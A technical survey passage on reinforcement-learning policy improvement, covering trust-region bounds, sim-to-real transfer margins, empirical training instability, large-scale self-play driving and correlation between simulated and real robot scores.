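One of the paper's proofs shows why α is squared. Two policies that differ by at most α can run side by side so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step. The surrogate correctly accounts for their first disagreement and is inaccurate only after a second. The chance of two disagreements is proportional to α². In the example, the second disagreement is going fast at the bend.

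Schulman and colleagues then replaced α² with the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in any state. KL divergence is another measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it is never smaller than the square of the total variation distance. The penalty constant stays the same. For γ = 0.99, as in ANYmal's training, and ε = 1, it is

C = 4 × 1 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no discounted return can exceed 100 at this discount factor. Changing the action probabilities by one percentage point (α = 0.01) gives a penalty of 3.96. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most 200α, or 2 for this change, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement from a step of this size. The largest improvement it can guarantee is about 0.25, which requires a step of about a quarter of a percentage point and the largest possible predicted gain.

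The constant is so large because mistakes can affect many later steps. It would be only 360 with γ = 0.9, which gives little weight to rewards more than a few dozen steps away.

### What TRPO and PPO keep

Schulman and colleagues wrote that the theoretical penalty would lead to "prohibitively small steps". Their algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), instead maximizes the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence below a fixed limit δ. They set δ to 0.01 in all their experiments. If the divergence reached 0.01 in some state, the theoretical penalty would be 396, nearly four times the largest possible return.

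TRPO also limits the average divergence over visited states instead of the largest divergence in any state. It estimates advantages from samples, although the theorem assumes they are exact.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) later gave a theoretical basis for limiting the average divergence. It proves a bound with an average divergence in the penalty, which implies a maximum amount by which a TRPO update can lower the return. This maximum is too large to be useful in practice. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and advantages of up to 1, it is about 1,400, again on a scale where no return exceeds 100.

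PPO, the algorithm that trained ANYmal, controls the step differently. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Once this ratio leaves a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this clipping as a way to control the size of updates. Clipping is weaker than a hard limit because a single network sets the probabilities in every state, so changes that suit other samples can push a ratio far outside the range. Clipping also has no direct effect in states missing from the batch.

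| Method | Limit on the step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | Mixing rate based on the measured advantage | Improvement with high probability, averaged over restart states |
| TRPO in theory | Penalty of C times the largest KL divergence | No loss, if advantages are exact |
| TRPO in practice | Average KL divergence of at most δ | A very loose limit on the loss, if advantages are exact |
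| PPO | Clipped probability ratios in the batch | None |

The loose bounds cover the worst possible environment, and updates are less risky in most environments, so the bounds don't show that ordinary updates are harmful. Schulman and colleagues reported that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement" and learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. An older method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forwards. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) likewise describes trust-region steps as usually improving the policy. But the TRPO paper's learning curves for these robots are averages over five runs, and an average can rise smoothly even when performance drops in individual runs.

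### More data or smaller steps

An update can fail because its data are noisy or because its step is too large. More data per update reduces the noise. In the two-decision example, suppose the algorithm knows the exact advantages and only the sampled episodes are random. The standard estimate of whether to raise or lower p then has the wrong sign about 8% of the time with 10 episodes and about 0.4% of the time with 100. But raising p from 0.1 to 0.7 would lower the return by 1.8 even with unlimited episodes.

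Achiam's bound for estimated advantages separates the two problems. The penalty on changing the policy is proportional to

2[c + γε′/(1 − γ)],

where c is the largest error in the estimated advantages and ε′ is the new policy's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any state. More data can reduce c. The other term comes from the shift in visited states and remains even with perfect estimates.

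Their relative importance depends on the step size. With γ = 0.99 and c = ε′ = 1, the total is 200, and perfect estimates would reduce it only to 198. If the new policy changes action probabilities by at most one percentage point and no advantage exceeds 1, ε′ is at most 0.02. The total is then about 6, and perfect estimates would reduce it by a third. Better data therefore help more when steps are small. But smaller steps also mean more updates, and each needs its own batch.

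More data can be slow to help when the policy rarely visits the important states. Kakade and Langford give an example with two states in which the policy initially spends 20% of its time in the second. Early learning favors staying in the first state, which reduces the share of time in the second to about one in ten million. The return stays almost flat for a long time because improving it requires learning what to do in the second state. At the lowest point, only about one in a hundred batches of 98,304 samples, the batch size Rudin and colleagues used, would include a visit to that state.

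*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that when a network or other approximation represents the values, its errors can corrupt updates and cause oscillation even with infinite data. The paper also points out that no version of conservative policy iteration or a later extension had kept the guarantee for every step when using such approximations.

### When a simulated gain carries over

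Suppose an update really does raise the simulated return by g. Let Δ be the largest difference between simulated and real return for either the old or the new policy. The new policy's real return is at least its simulated return minus Δ, and the old policy's real return is at most its simulated return plus Δ. Therefore

J_real(π′) − J_real(π) ≥ g − 2Δ.

With g = 8 and Δ = 5, the real return could fall by 2. For example, the old policy might score 50 in simulation and 55 in reality, while the new one scores 58 in simulation and 53 in reality. More simulated episodes could confirm the gain of 8 to any precision, but they would not rule out this loss.

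A simulated gain guarantees a real one only if it exceeds 2Δ. Under the simulation lemma, an episode of 50 steps with a mismatch of 0.001 gives Δ = 2.5, so the gain must exceed 5, a tenth of the largest possible return. A single update rarely gains that much, but a whole training run may. If Δ is 5 for the first and last policies and the simulated return rises from 10 to 90, the real return must rise by at least 70, because 2Δ is subtracted only once for the whole run. If the last hundred updates add only 3 to the simulated return, then with the same Δ the real return could fall by as much as 7 over those updates.

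The condition is often stricter than necessary. The real gain is exactly g minus the change in the transfer drop, so it equals g if the simulator overstates both policies' performance by the same amount, as in one version of the two-route example.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which whether a new policy counts as an improvement depends on how it is compared with the old one. Both policies pass through a state whose outcome is uncertain. The old policy earns either 10 or −10, depending on which version of that state is real, and the new policy earns 1 more in both cases. A test that compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the old policy's best, 10, rejects the new policy. A test that compares the two policies under each version of the state finds that the new policy always earns 1 more.

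Finding the policy with the best guaranteed gain by this joint comparison is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the model as exact for the old policy's actions. The resulting policy tends to keep the old actions where the model is uncertain and change them where it is accurate. In a simulated customer-service problem, this approximation improved on the old policy even with few samples. Simply optimizing the policy in the model could produce one much worse than the old policy, especially when the model was built from few samples.

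In that experiment, the samples came from the target system and were used to build the model, so more samples reduced the mismatch itself. But guaranteeing a limit on the mismatch takes many samples. For a system with 100 states and 4 actions, the paper's formula requires about 39 million observations of each action in each state to establish, with 95% confidence, that the total variation distance is at most 0.001 everywhere.

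### Improvement in the worst simulator

Domain randomization usually maximizes the average return over simulators, so an update can make the policy worse in some of them. In *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021) instead tried to raise the return in the worst simulator with every update.

They proved that a policy's return in the simulator where it does worst is at least its average return across simulators minus two penalties, one for how much the worst simulator's dynamics differ from the others' and one for the size of the policy update. Their algorithm finds the worst simulator for the current policy, then scores each simulator by the policy's return in it minus a penalty for its distance from the worst one. A PPO update then uses only data from simulators that score at least as high as the worst one. Training therefore combines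 simulators similar to the worst one with more distant ones where the policy already does well.

The theorem on steady improvement assumes that the worst simulators in successive rounds give similar returns. This is a strong assumption, because an update could fix one weakness in the policy and expose another. For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the theorem's penalty on differences in dynamics is 19,800 times the average difference, which would leave very few simulators to train on. In the practical version, Jiang and colleagues replaced this penalty with an adjustable constant multiplied by the distance between the simulators' physical parameters, and used the worst 10% of simulators instead of the single worst.

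They tested the algorithm on six simulated tasks with four random seeds each. On a one-legged hopping robot, the average return was almost the same as with ordinary domain randomization, but the return in the worst 10% of simulators was 2,048 instead of 1,254. On a running robot, the return in the worst 10% rose from 1,883 to 2,167, but the average fell from 2,970 to 2,537. The policies also did better in simulators outside the training range, although every method got worse as friction decreased. They did not test the policies on hardware, and the guarantee covers only simulators in the randomized range.

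Other researchers have combined the two ideas. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) presents an algorithm with guarantees at each training iteration on worst-case reward and on the violation of constraints such as safety limits. In *Cyclic Policy Distillation* (2022), Kadokawa, Zhu and colleagues divided the randomized range into smaller parts and trained a separate policy for each. They used the mixing rate from conservative policy iteration to transfer what one policy had learned to its neighbour, then combined all the policies into one. Their experiments included a real robot that disperses balls. They acknowledged that approximation errors and noisy observations remove the guarantee that an update will improve the policy.

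*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses the trust-region bound as the basis for training language-model agents to tolerate perturbations.

### Improvement measured on real data

Data from the real system can support a guarantee about J_real without a simulator. In high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, the user chooses a minimum acceptable return and a permitted probability of error. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) defines an algorithm as safe if the probability that it proposes a policy below the minimum is at most the permitted error. If the user sets the minimum at the current policy's return, the probability that the algorithm proposes a worse policy is at most the permitted error. If no candidate passes the safety test, the current policy stays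 in place.

The test uses importance sampling to estimate the new policy's return from episodes recorded under the old policy. It gives each episode a weight equal to the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The algorithm then calculates a lower confidence limit from the weighted returns. Some limits hold for any distribution of returns. Others, based on the t-test or on resampling the data, are approximate, and the 2020 paper calls algorithms that use them "semi-safe".

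Long episodes make importance sampling very inefficient. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Over 50 steps, the weights vary so much that the estimate needs roughly seven times as many episodes as a direct test of the new policy. Over 1,000 steps, the length of ANYmal's longest training episodes, it needs about 10¹⁷ times as many. The method is therefore much better suited to short interactions, such as a few recommendations to a customer, than to walking.

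Another family of methods changes the policy only where there are enough data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) gives a probabilistic guarantee of improvement from a fixed set of recordings. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) explains that the new policy must copy the old one for any state and action where the data are too uncertain. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) criticizes the earlier guarantees as too loose in practice. Its method makes only a few changes, at states where the data support confidence in a gain. A clinician could review such a short list before anyone uses the changes. However, these methods can't improve the policy in situations the recordings barely cover, even if much better actions exist.

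### The cost of testing a gain

The simplest check on an update is to run both policies and compare their returns. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, the difference between two averages of n episodes has a standard error of 20√(2/n). For a measured difference of 2, the 95% confidence interval excludes zero when

1.96 × 20√(2/n) < 2,

which requires about 770 episodes per policy. This is still a weak test. If the true difference is 2, the measured difference will fall below 2 about half the time, and the test will then miss the gain. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,570 episodes per policy. A gain of 1 would need four times as many episodes.

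Testing two policies for 770 episodes each on a robot with 20-second episodes, like ANYmal, would take nearly nine hours of continuous walking, not counting resets, repairs and battery changes. The 4,096 simulated copies that Rudin and colleagues used could finish all of these episodes in 20 seconds of simulated time. However, this would establish a gain only in J_sim, so the 2Δ margin would still apply.

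Even in simulation, comparing the policies before and after each of ANYmal's 1,500 updates over 770 full-length episodes would take about 2.3 billion samples, nearly 16 times as many as the training itself. If none of the updates had any effect, about 38 of the 1,500 comparisons would still show a significant gain by chance.

Comparing the two policies takes fewer episodes when the test conditions are matched. In a simulator, both policies can face the same starting positions, terrain and random disturbances, so much of the variation cancels in the comparison. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.75, about 190 pairs are enough instead of 770 episodes per policy. On hardware, engineers can match the starting position and the floor but can't replay every slip or sensor error, so the reduction is usually smaller.

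## Experiments inside simulators on unstable training and scale

Researchers have trained and tested policies in the same simulator to study how often ordinary updates make a policy worse, which the theorems don't establish. In these experiments, differences between the simulator and the real world can't explain a bad result, so any unreliability must come from the training method, the network or the task. A simulator also lets researchers restart from one saved policy and try a thousand different updates, which would be impractical on a robot.

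The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2023. They used Atari games and simple simulated bodies, such as Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, that earn reward for moving forward. Many used much smaller batches than current robot training does, so their numbers come from an earlier stage of the field.

### Gradient estimates and batch size

A policy update follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the objective fastest. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the accuracy of these estimates at several points during training with PPO and TRPO. For each saved policy, they calculated ten estimates from separate batches and compared them with a reference gradient based on ten million simulated samples. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0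 for vectors at right angles.

Standard implementations at the time used about 2,000 samples per update. With that many, the estimates matched the reference poorly, and some had zero or negative similarity to it. Accuracy was lower on Humanoid than on the easier tasks and declined as training progressed. One possible reason is that steps from the same episode resemble each other. A batch of 2,000 steps contains 100 episodes if the robot falls after 20 steps, but only two if it stays up for 1,000.

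The policies still improved. In a network with 10,000 parameters, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.01 to the true gradient. An estimate with a similarity of 0.1 is mostly noise but much better than chance, and a small enough step along it raises the objective.

If the samples in a batch are independent, the similarity to the true gradient is roughly

1/√(1 + k/n),

where n is the number of samples and k measures the noise in one sample relative to the size of the gradient. Suppose the similarity is 0.1 with 2,000 samples. It would then be about 0.58 with the 98,304 samples that Rudin and colleagues used per update, and reaching 0.9 would take about 840,000.

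Ilyas and colleagues found that early in training, changes that raised the surrogate objective also tended to raise the actual return. Later, with the usual batch size, many such changes lowered the return. Using several orders of magnitude more samples made the surrogate match the return much more closely for TRPO. For PPO, they consistently found update directions that lowered the return even with the larger samples. They examined selected points in training, so the result doesn't show how often such updates occur.

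The critic was inaccurate too. On Walker2d its predictions differed from the actual returns by about 50%, even though it fitted its training targets well. Those targets depend partly on the critic's earlier predictions, so fitting them well does not guarantee accurate values. The critic still helped, as policies trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.

### Where PPO's gains come from

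The standard PPO code contains several additions that the original description of the algorithm barely mentions. For example, it rescales rewards, normalizes observations and can lower the learning rate during training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, tested how much these additions contribute. They trained at least 80 agents for each average in this table:

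| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without the additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions raised the average return by 9% to 76%, depending on the task and algorithm. Switching between TRPO and PPO had a less consistent effect. With the additions, PPO did better on Walker2d, TRPO on Humanoid, and the two were nearly equal on Hopper.

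Clipping, which is meant to limit how much PPO changes the policy in each update, made little difference on Hopper and Humanoid. On Walker2d, PPO scored 425 points higher with clipping, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes the experiment as showing that PPO performs indistinguishably without clipping, which is too strong for Walker2d.

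Clipping also failed to keep the probability ratios within their range. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so clipping does not change the first gradient step or limit its size. In the Humanoid experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. The average KL divergence still stayed small when the researchers had tuned the training settings well. PPO's stability therefore depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which the improvement theorems do not cover.

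All these methods collected 2,048 samples per update, so the differences come from how the code used the data. Some coding errors would also remain however much data was collected. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a common one, in which the program treats reaching a time limit as a fall. If a robot earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the value of continuing to walk is 100, but the faulty program records it as zero. More samples would make the critic's estimate more precise without correcting this error.

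### Differences between random seeds

The random seed determines the network's initial parameters and the random choices made during training. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different policies. For PPO on Walker2d, Engstrom and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval of 3,157 to 3,426 for the average return. If this interval came from 80 agents, the standard deviation between agents was about 610. The spread was similar for PPO without the additions. If returns were normally distributed, a developer who trained one agent with each version would see the weaker version score higher about a quarter of the time.

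Testing a single policy for longer does not remove this uncertainty. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL* (2021) reports that returns varied much more between training runs than between repeated tests of the same policy. To check whether the tasks demanded great precision, the researchers replaced some of a trained policy's actions with random ones. Performance declined gradually as they replaced more, so the tasks tolerated some error. This suggests that the variation comes from the training process.

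Developers therefore need more training runs to compare methods reliably, but large runs are expensive. For example, *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) used three seeds in its driving experiments. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average, compared with 0.22 for 80 runs.

### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often an update changes a policy's preferred action. They studied variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and normally chooses the one with the highest estimate. On 15 Atari games, a single update based on 32 samples changed the preferred action in about 9% of states. Over a training run of ten million updates, that is about a million changes per state.

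This was far more than experts expected. The researchers asked over 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

Most of these changes do not seem to improve the policy. Late in training, when scores had stopped rising, each update still changed the policy's preferred action in about 5% of states. This happened even in Pong, where the policy was arguably already optimal.

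Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. It stayed high when they trained on data from a fixed policy and when they replaced the changing training targets with actual returns. It fell sharply when they trained only a linear function instead of a deep network. The network uses the same parameters for every state, so an update based on a few states also changes the estimated values of many others.

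A high rate of churn doesn't necessarily lower the return, because several actions may be almost equally good. The measure also doesn't apply directly to ANYmal, whose policy outputs continuous joint positions rather than choosing from a short list of actions.

### Neighbouring policies with different returns

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how single updates affect the return in continuous control. They took 600 policies trained with PPO, TD3 or SAC. For each policy, they tried 1,000 updates, each based on a different batch of data, and ran each resulting policy for 1,000 steps. The simulator was deterministic and every run started from the same state, so any difference in return came from the update.

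Many policies were fragile. In the worst cases, about 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. Other policies with a similar average return had almost no such failures. In one pair of Hopper policies, the fragile one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster, while the stable one hopped upright. The failing policies typically moved as well as the successful ones until a sudden misstep.

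Small differences between policies can cause such failures because each action affects the next state. If a difference in position grows by 2% per step, it becomes 400 million times larger over 1,000 steps, unless something limits it. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) shows mathematically that if differences grow faster than the discount factor shrinks later rewards, the return can vary so irregularly with the policy's parameters that it has no gradient.

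*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) reports the same sensitivity without reinforcement learning, in policies trained to copy demonstrations. The training error changed smoothly with the parameters, but policies with neighbouring parameters differed in reward by more than half of the maximum, so a smooth training curve does not imply stable behaviour.

Larger batches would make the possible updates more alike, but would not alone make a fragile gait more stable. Rahn and colleagues therefore tried rejecting harmful updates. Before accepting an update to a TD3 policy, their method sampled the updates that could follow it and checked how bad the worst results were. Within 40 updates, this reduced the probability of severe drops more than ordinary training did.

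Such checks use many samples. Running 1,000 altered policies for 1,000 steps each takes a million simulated steps, as many as an entire TD3 training run in the study. At the speed of Rudin and colleagues' parallel simulator, this would take about eight seconds. For a policy that already scores well, checking for fragility may be a better use of extra simulated samples than further training.

*Moments Matter* (2026) proposes a version of PPO that aims to narrow the range of returns after an update. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares PPO with evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies of a network and move its parameters towards the better ones. Across 13 sets of results on simple control and grid tasks, the evolved policies tolerated parameter changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did, depending on the definition of failure.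 This is consistent with the method, which scores a policy by how well its altered copies perform.

These experiments changed the policy but not the environment. Rahn and colleagues suggest that fragile policies may also perform badly under the small environmental changes that come with moving to a real robot. This is plausible because both kinds of change can push a robot out of a stable gait, but the experiments did not include hardware.

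### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn from new data. Dohare and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that standard networks trained on a long series of changing tasks got worse at learning, until they learned no better than shallow networks.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, includes a test with a simulated four-legged Ant on ground whose friction changed during training. PPO did well at first, but its performance fell sharply as the friction kept changing. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a small share of the network's least useful units. In the Ant test, it helped but did not fully preserve PPO's ability to learn. Based on its stronger results in other tasks, Dohare and colleagues concluded that neural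 networks do not inherently lose plasticity.

Algorithms other than PPO also have this problem. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and an improved version called Rainbow did poorly in continual learning. Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network failed to learn a new task, its training objective had become flat in most directions, which left gradient descent with little slope to follow.

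PPO still has this weakness in recent comparisons. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, 27% of PPO's checkpoints from the last five tasks in a series did not solve their task, compared with 3% of a genetic algorithm's.

These results matter most for robots that keep learning after deployment. A policy that is trained once on a fixed range of simulators and then frozen is less at risk, because it doesn't have to learn a long series of new tasks.

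### Whether the fluctuation matters

Some fluctuation during training may be useful. DQN normally explores by taking occasional random actions, but Schaul and colleagues found that it still did well in many games without them, because its preferred actions changed often enough for it to try alternatives. When they also limited these changes by choosing actions with an older copy of the network, updated only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games.

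But exploration required much less churn than training produced. Refreshing the copy about once every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. A frozen policy no longer learns, so it gains nothing from this form of exploration.

A developer can also save many checkpoints and deploy the best one, so a bad update late in training doesn't have to reach the robot. This works for many drops in J_sim, but the developer has to test the chosen checkpoint again, because the highest score is usually partly luck. Suppose 100 checkpoints are equally good, returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, and the developer tests each checkpoint for ten episodes. The highest average will overstate that checkpoint's true return by about 16 points. Testing it on new simulated episodes would correct the error with little compute.

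Choosing the checkpoint with the highest return may still yield a fragile policy, because Rahn and colleagues found fragile and stable policies with similar returns. They advise against simply deploying the last policy from a training run. Choosing the highest-return checkpoint also does not help a robot that keeps learning after deployment, unless engineers test each new update before the robot uses it. The checkpoint that scores best in simulation may not be the best on the real robot, and only hardware tests can establish whether it is.

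### Driving policies trained at very large scale

Self-play driving provides some of the strongest evidence that more simulated samples can improve reliability. In self-play, copies of the same policy control all the vehicles, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy learns. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. The run used more than a trillion steps and took less than ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

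The researchers trained with PPO, using 256,000 samples in each gradient update. Most of the data were not very informative, because driving in a straight line soon became easy to predict. So they discarded up to 80% of the samples, keeping those in which an action did clearly better or worse than expected.

Skill improved over a huge range of training lengths. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one:

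| Simulated training steps | Behaviour at the obstruction |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | Cars begin to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | Cars in the left lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | All cars get through in 100 trials |

A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, took a trillion steps to master. After 10 billion steps, the policy could drive but often failed in difficult traffic, and longer training corrected those failures.

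The policy also scored higher than the best earlier systems in three simulators that it had not trained in, even though some of those systems were built specifically for one of the simulators. CARLA tests routes of 1 to 3 kilometres with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax recreate short scenes from recordings of real traffic. The policy coped with real road maps, errors from real sensors and vehicles controlled by other programs.

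In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others involved simulated drivers swerving into the car or scenes that began during a collision. The developers made these judgements themselves, but they released videos of the incidents.

The paper reports an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States. But the policy's average was measured in the Gigaflow simulator, where the same policy controlled all the other vehicles. The researchers had also reduced the random disturbances and set every driver to prioritise safety.

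The outside tests were much too short to confirm such a low rate. Each Waymax scene covers less than 100 metres, so all 44,097 total less than 4,410 kilometres. Five avoidable collisions over that distance is at least one per 880 kilometres. The scenes include many merges and difficult turns, so this is not an estimate of the crash rate in everyday driving, but it shows how much the 3 million figure depends on the test conditions.

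### Unfamiliar traffic and real roads

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer self-play prepares a policy for other drivers. They trained PPO policies for up to 100 billion steps and tested checkpoints in 1,000 difficult scenes. With a simple reward, the policy caused almost no collisions when copies of itself drove the other cars. When the other cars followed a standard set of rules, its collision rate was about ten times higher and did not fall steadily as training continued. The difference was even larger with a more detailed reward.

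The policy's overall scores showed a similar pattern. It scored 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself, 46.7 among rule-based cars and 38.8 among cars that replayed recorded human driving. Part of this decline occurred because the traffic was harder, since a rule-based planner called PDM, which had not trained with any of these drivers, also dropped from 29.1 to 24.0 and 20.6 across the same conditions. The collision rates are therefore better evidence that the policy had adapted too closely to its own traffic.

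Gigaflow's training lasted ten times as long and randomized the maps, the vehicles and the weights in each driver's reward. Some drivers were cautious, while others ran red lights or occasionally drove against the traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues credit this variety of rewards for Gigaflow's ability to handle unfamiliar drivers. The explanation is convincing, but the two projects also differed in other ways, and neither result isolates the effect of variety. Gigaflow worked very well with a trillion varied samples, but that does not show that a trillion samples of uniform traffic would work as well.

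Later projects have tried other ways to make training more realistic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) add a small amount of human driving data to self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps.

Camera input is another obstacle. Gigaflow's policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which a real car would have to work out from its sensors. According to *Pictura* (2026), simulators fast enough for self-play have lacked camera views, so developers train a policy without them and then transfer it to camera input. *Pictura* instead draws a simplified view of the road during training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains policies directly from images, but the images in both papers are simulated.

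All of Gigaflow's published tests took place in simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that no one can make claims about self-play on physical roads until developers apply methods for transferring policies to reality. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a project that aims to eventually deploy a policy in the Estonian city of Tartu. The project follows Gigaflow's general approach with different software, but its policies have not matched Gigaflow's performance even in simulation.

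## Paired tests of whether simulated scores predict real performance

Gigaflow's published tests all took place in simulation. In a paired test, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on hardware, under conditions as similar as possible, and compare the two sets of scores.

Paired tests check whether the simulator ranks the policies in the right order. As in the two-route example, this is separate from how much performance drops in transfer. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that poor agreement between simulated and real scores is a problem even when real performance is high on average. If simulated improvements don't predict real ones, developers have to check most design changes on the robot, and the simulator no longer saves them time.

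### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For n policies it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and it averages 0 for unrelated ones.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies for robot arms in three simulators and on real hardware. In one test, the researchers changed the lighting and blurred the images. The policies ranked as follows in a simulator called REALM and in reality:

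| Policy | Simulated rank | Real rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| π0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| π0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| π0-FAST | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. A developer who trusted REALM would have deployed π0.5, which ranked second on the real robot.

A correlation of 0.6 from five policies is weak evidence. Of the 120 possible orders, 21 agree with the real ranking at least this well, so a simulator with no predictive value would do so 17.5% of the time. The number of policies therefore matters a great deal:

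| Policies | Chance that a random order is exactly right | Smallest ρ that is significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | None |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | None |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1 in 40,320 | 0.74 |
| 13 | 1 in 6.2 billion | 0.56 |

The real ranking is uncertain too. Each policy in this comparison made five real attempts at each of nine tasks. For a success rate near 50%, 45 attempts give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so two similar policies could easily swap ranks if the hardware test were repeated.

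Some studies use Pearson's correlation instead, which measures how closely the simulated and real scores themselves follow a straight line. It can be close to 1 even if two policies with similar scores swap ranks between simulation and reality, and one very weak policy can largely determine its value.

### Navigation agents that slid along walls

An early paired test showed how much the result can depend on a single simulator setting. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, used reinforcement learning to train nine navigation agents for 500 million simulated steps each. The agents had to guide a small wheeled robot to a given point in a laboratory with cardboard obstacles. The researchers scanned the room in three layouts and built a copy of each in the Habitat simulator. Every agent attempted five routes per layout, three times each, in both the real and the simulated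 room. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

The team used the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the coefficient was only 0.18 for success rate. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The coefficient was 0.60 for a second score, which also rewards short paths.

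Much of the problem came from agents exploiting the simulator. When an agent hit a wall in Habitat, it slid along the surface, and the simulator measured its path as a straight line that could pass through the wall. Agents learned to use this as a shortcut, but the real robot stopped on contact, so the same behaviour failed badly. More training steps in the same simulator would have kept rewarding the shortcut.

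Kadian and colleagues then tested the same agents in 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of motor noise. The correlation was highest with sliding off and no motor noise, at 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path-based score. The competition settings already had no motor noise, so the whole gain came from turning off sliding. On the path-based score, the number of pairs of agents that the simulator ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

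However, the researchers chose these settings using the same nine agents. Even without allowing for this search, the 95% confidence interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. Turning off sliding does have an independent justification, because the real robot stops at walls. Real motors are noisy, so the researchers took the zero-noise result as a sign that their noise model might not match the real robot.

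A low correlation doesn't always lead to a bad choice of agent. The agent with the best real path-based score, 0.74, also ranked first in simulation under the original settings. But it led by only 0.01 over two agents that scored 0.58 and 0.61 in reality. With the new settings, the lead was 0.06.

*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a similar effect for robot arms and hands. The correlation between simulated and real performance was −0.475 with a standard set of simulated tasks and 0.895 with simulations that matched the real test conditions more closely.

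### Converged checkpoints on a humanoid

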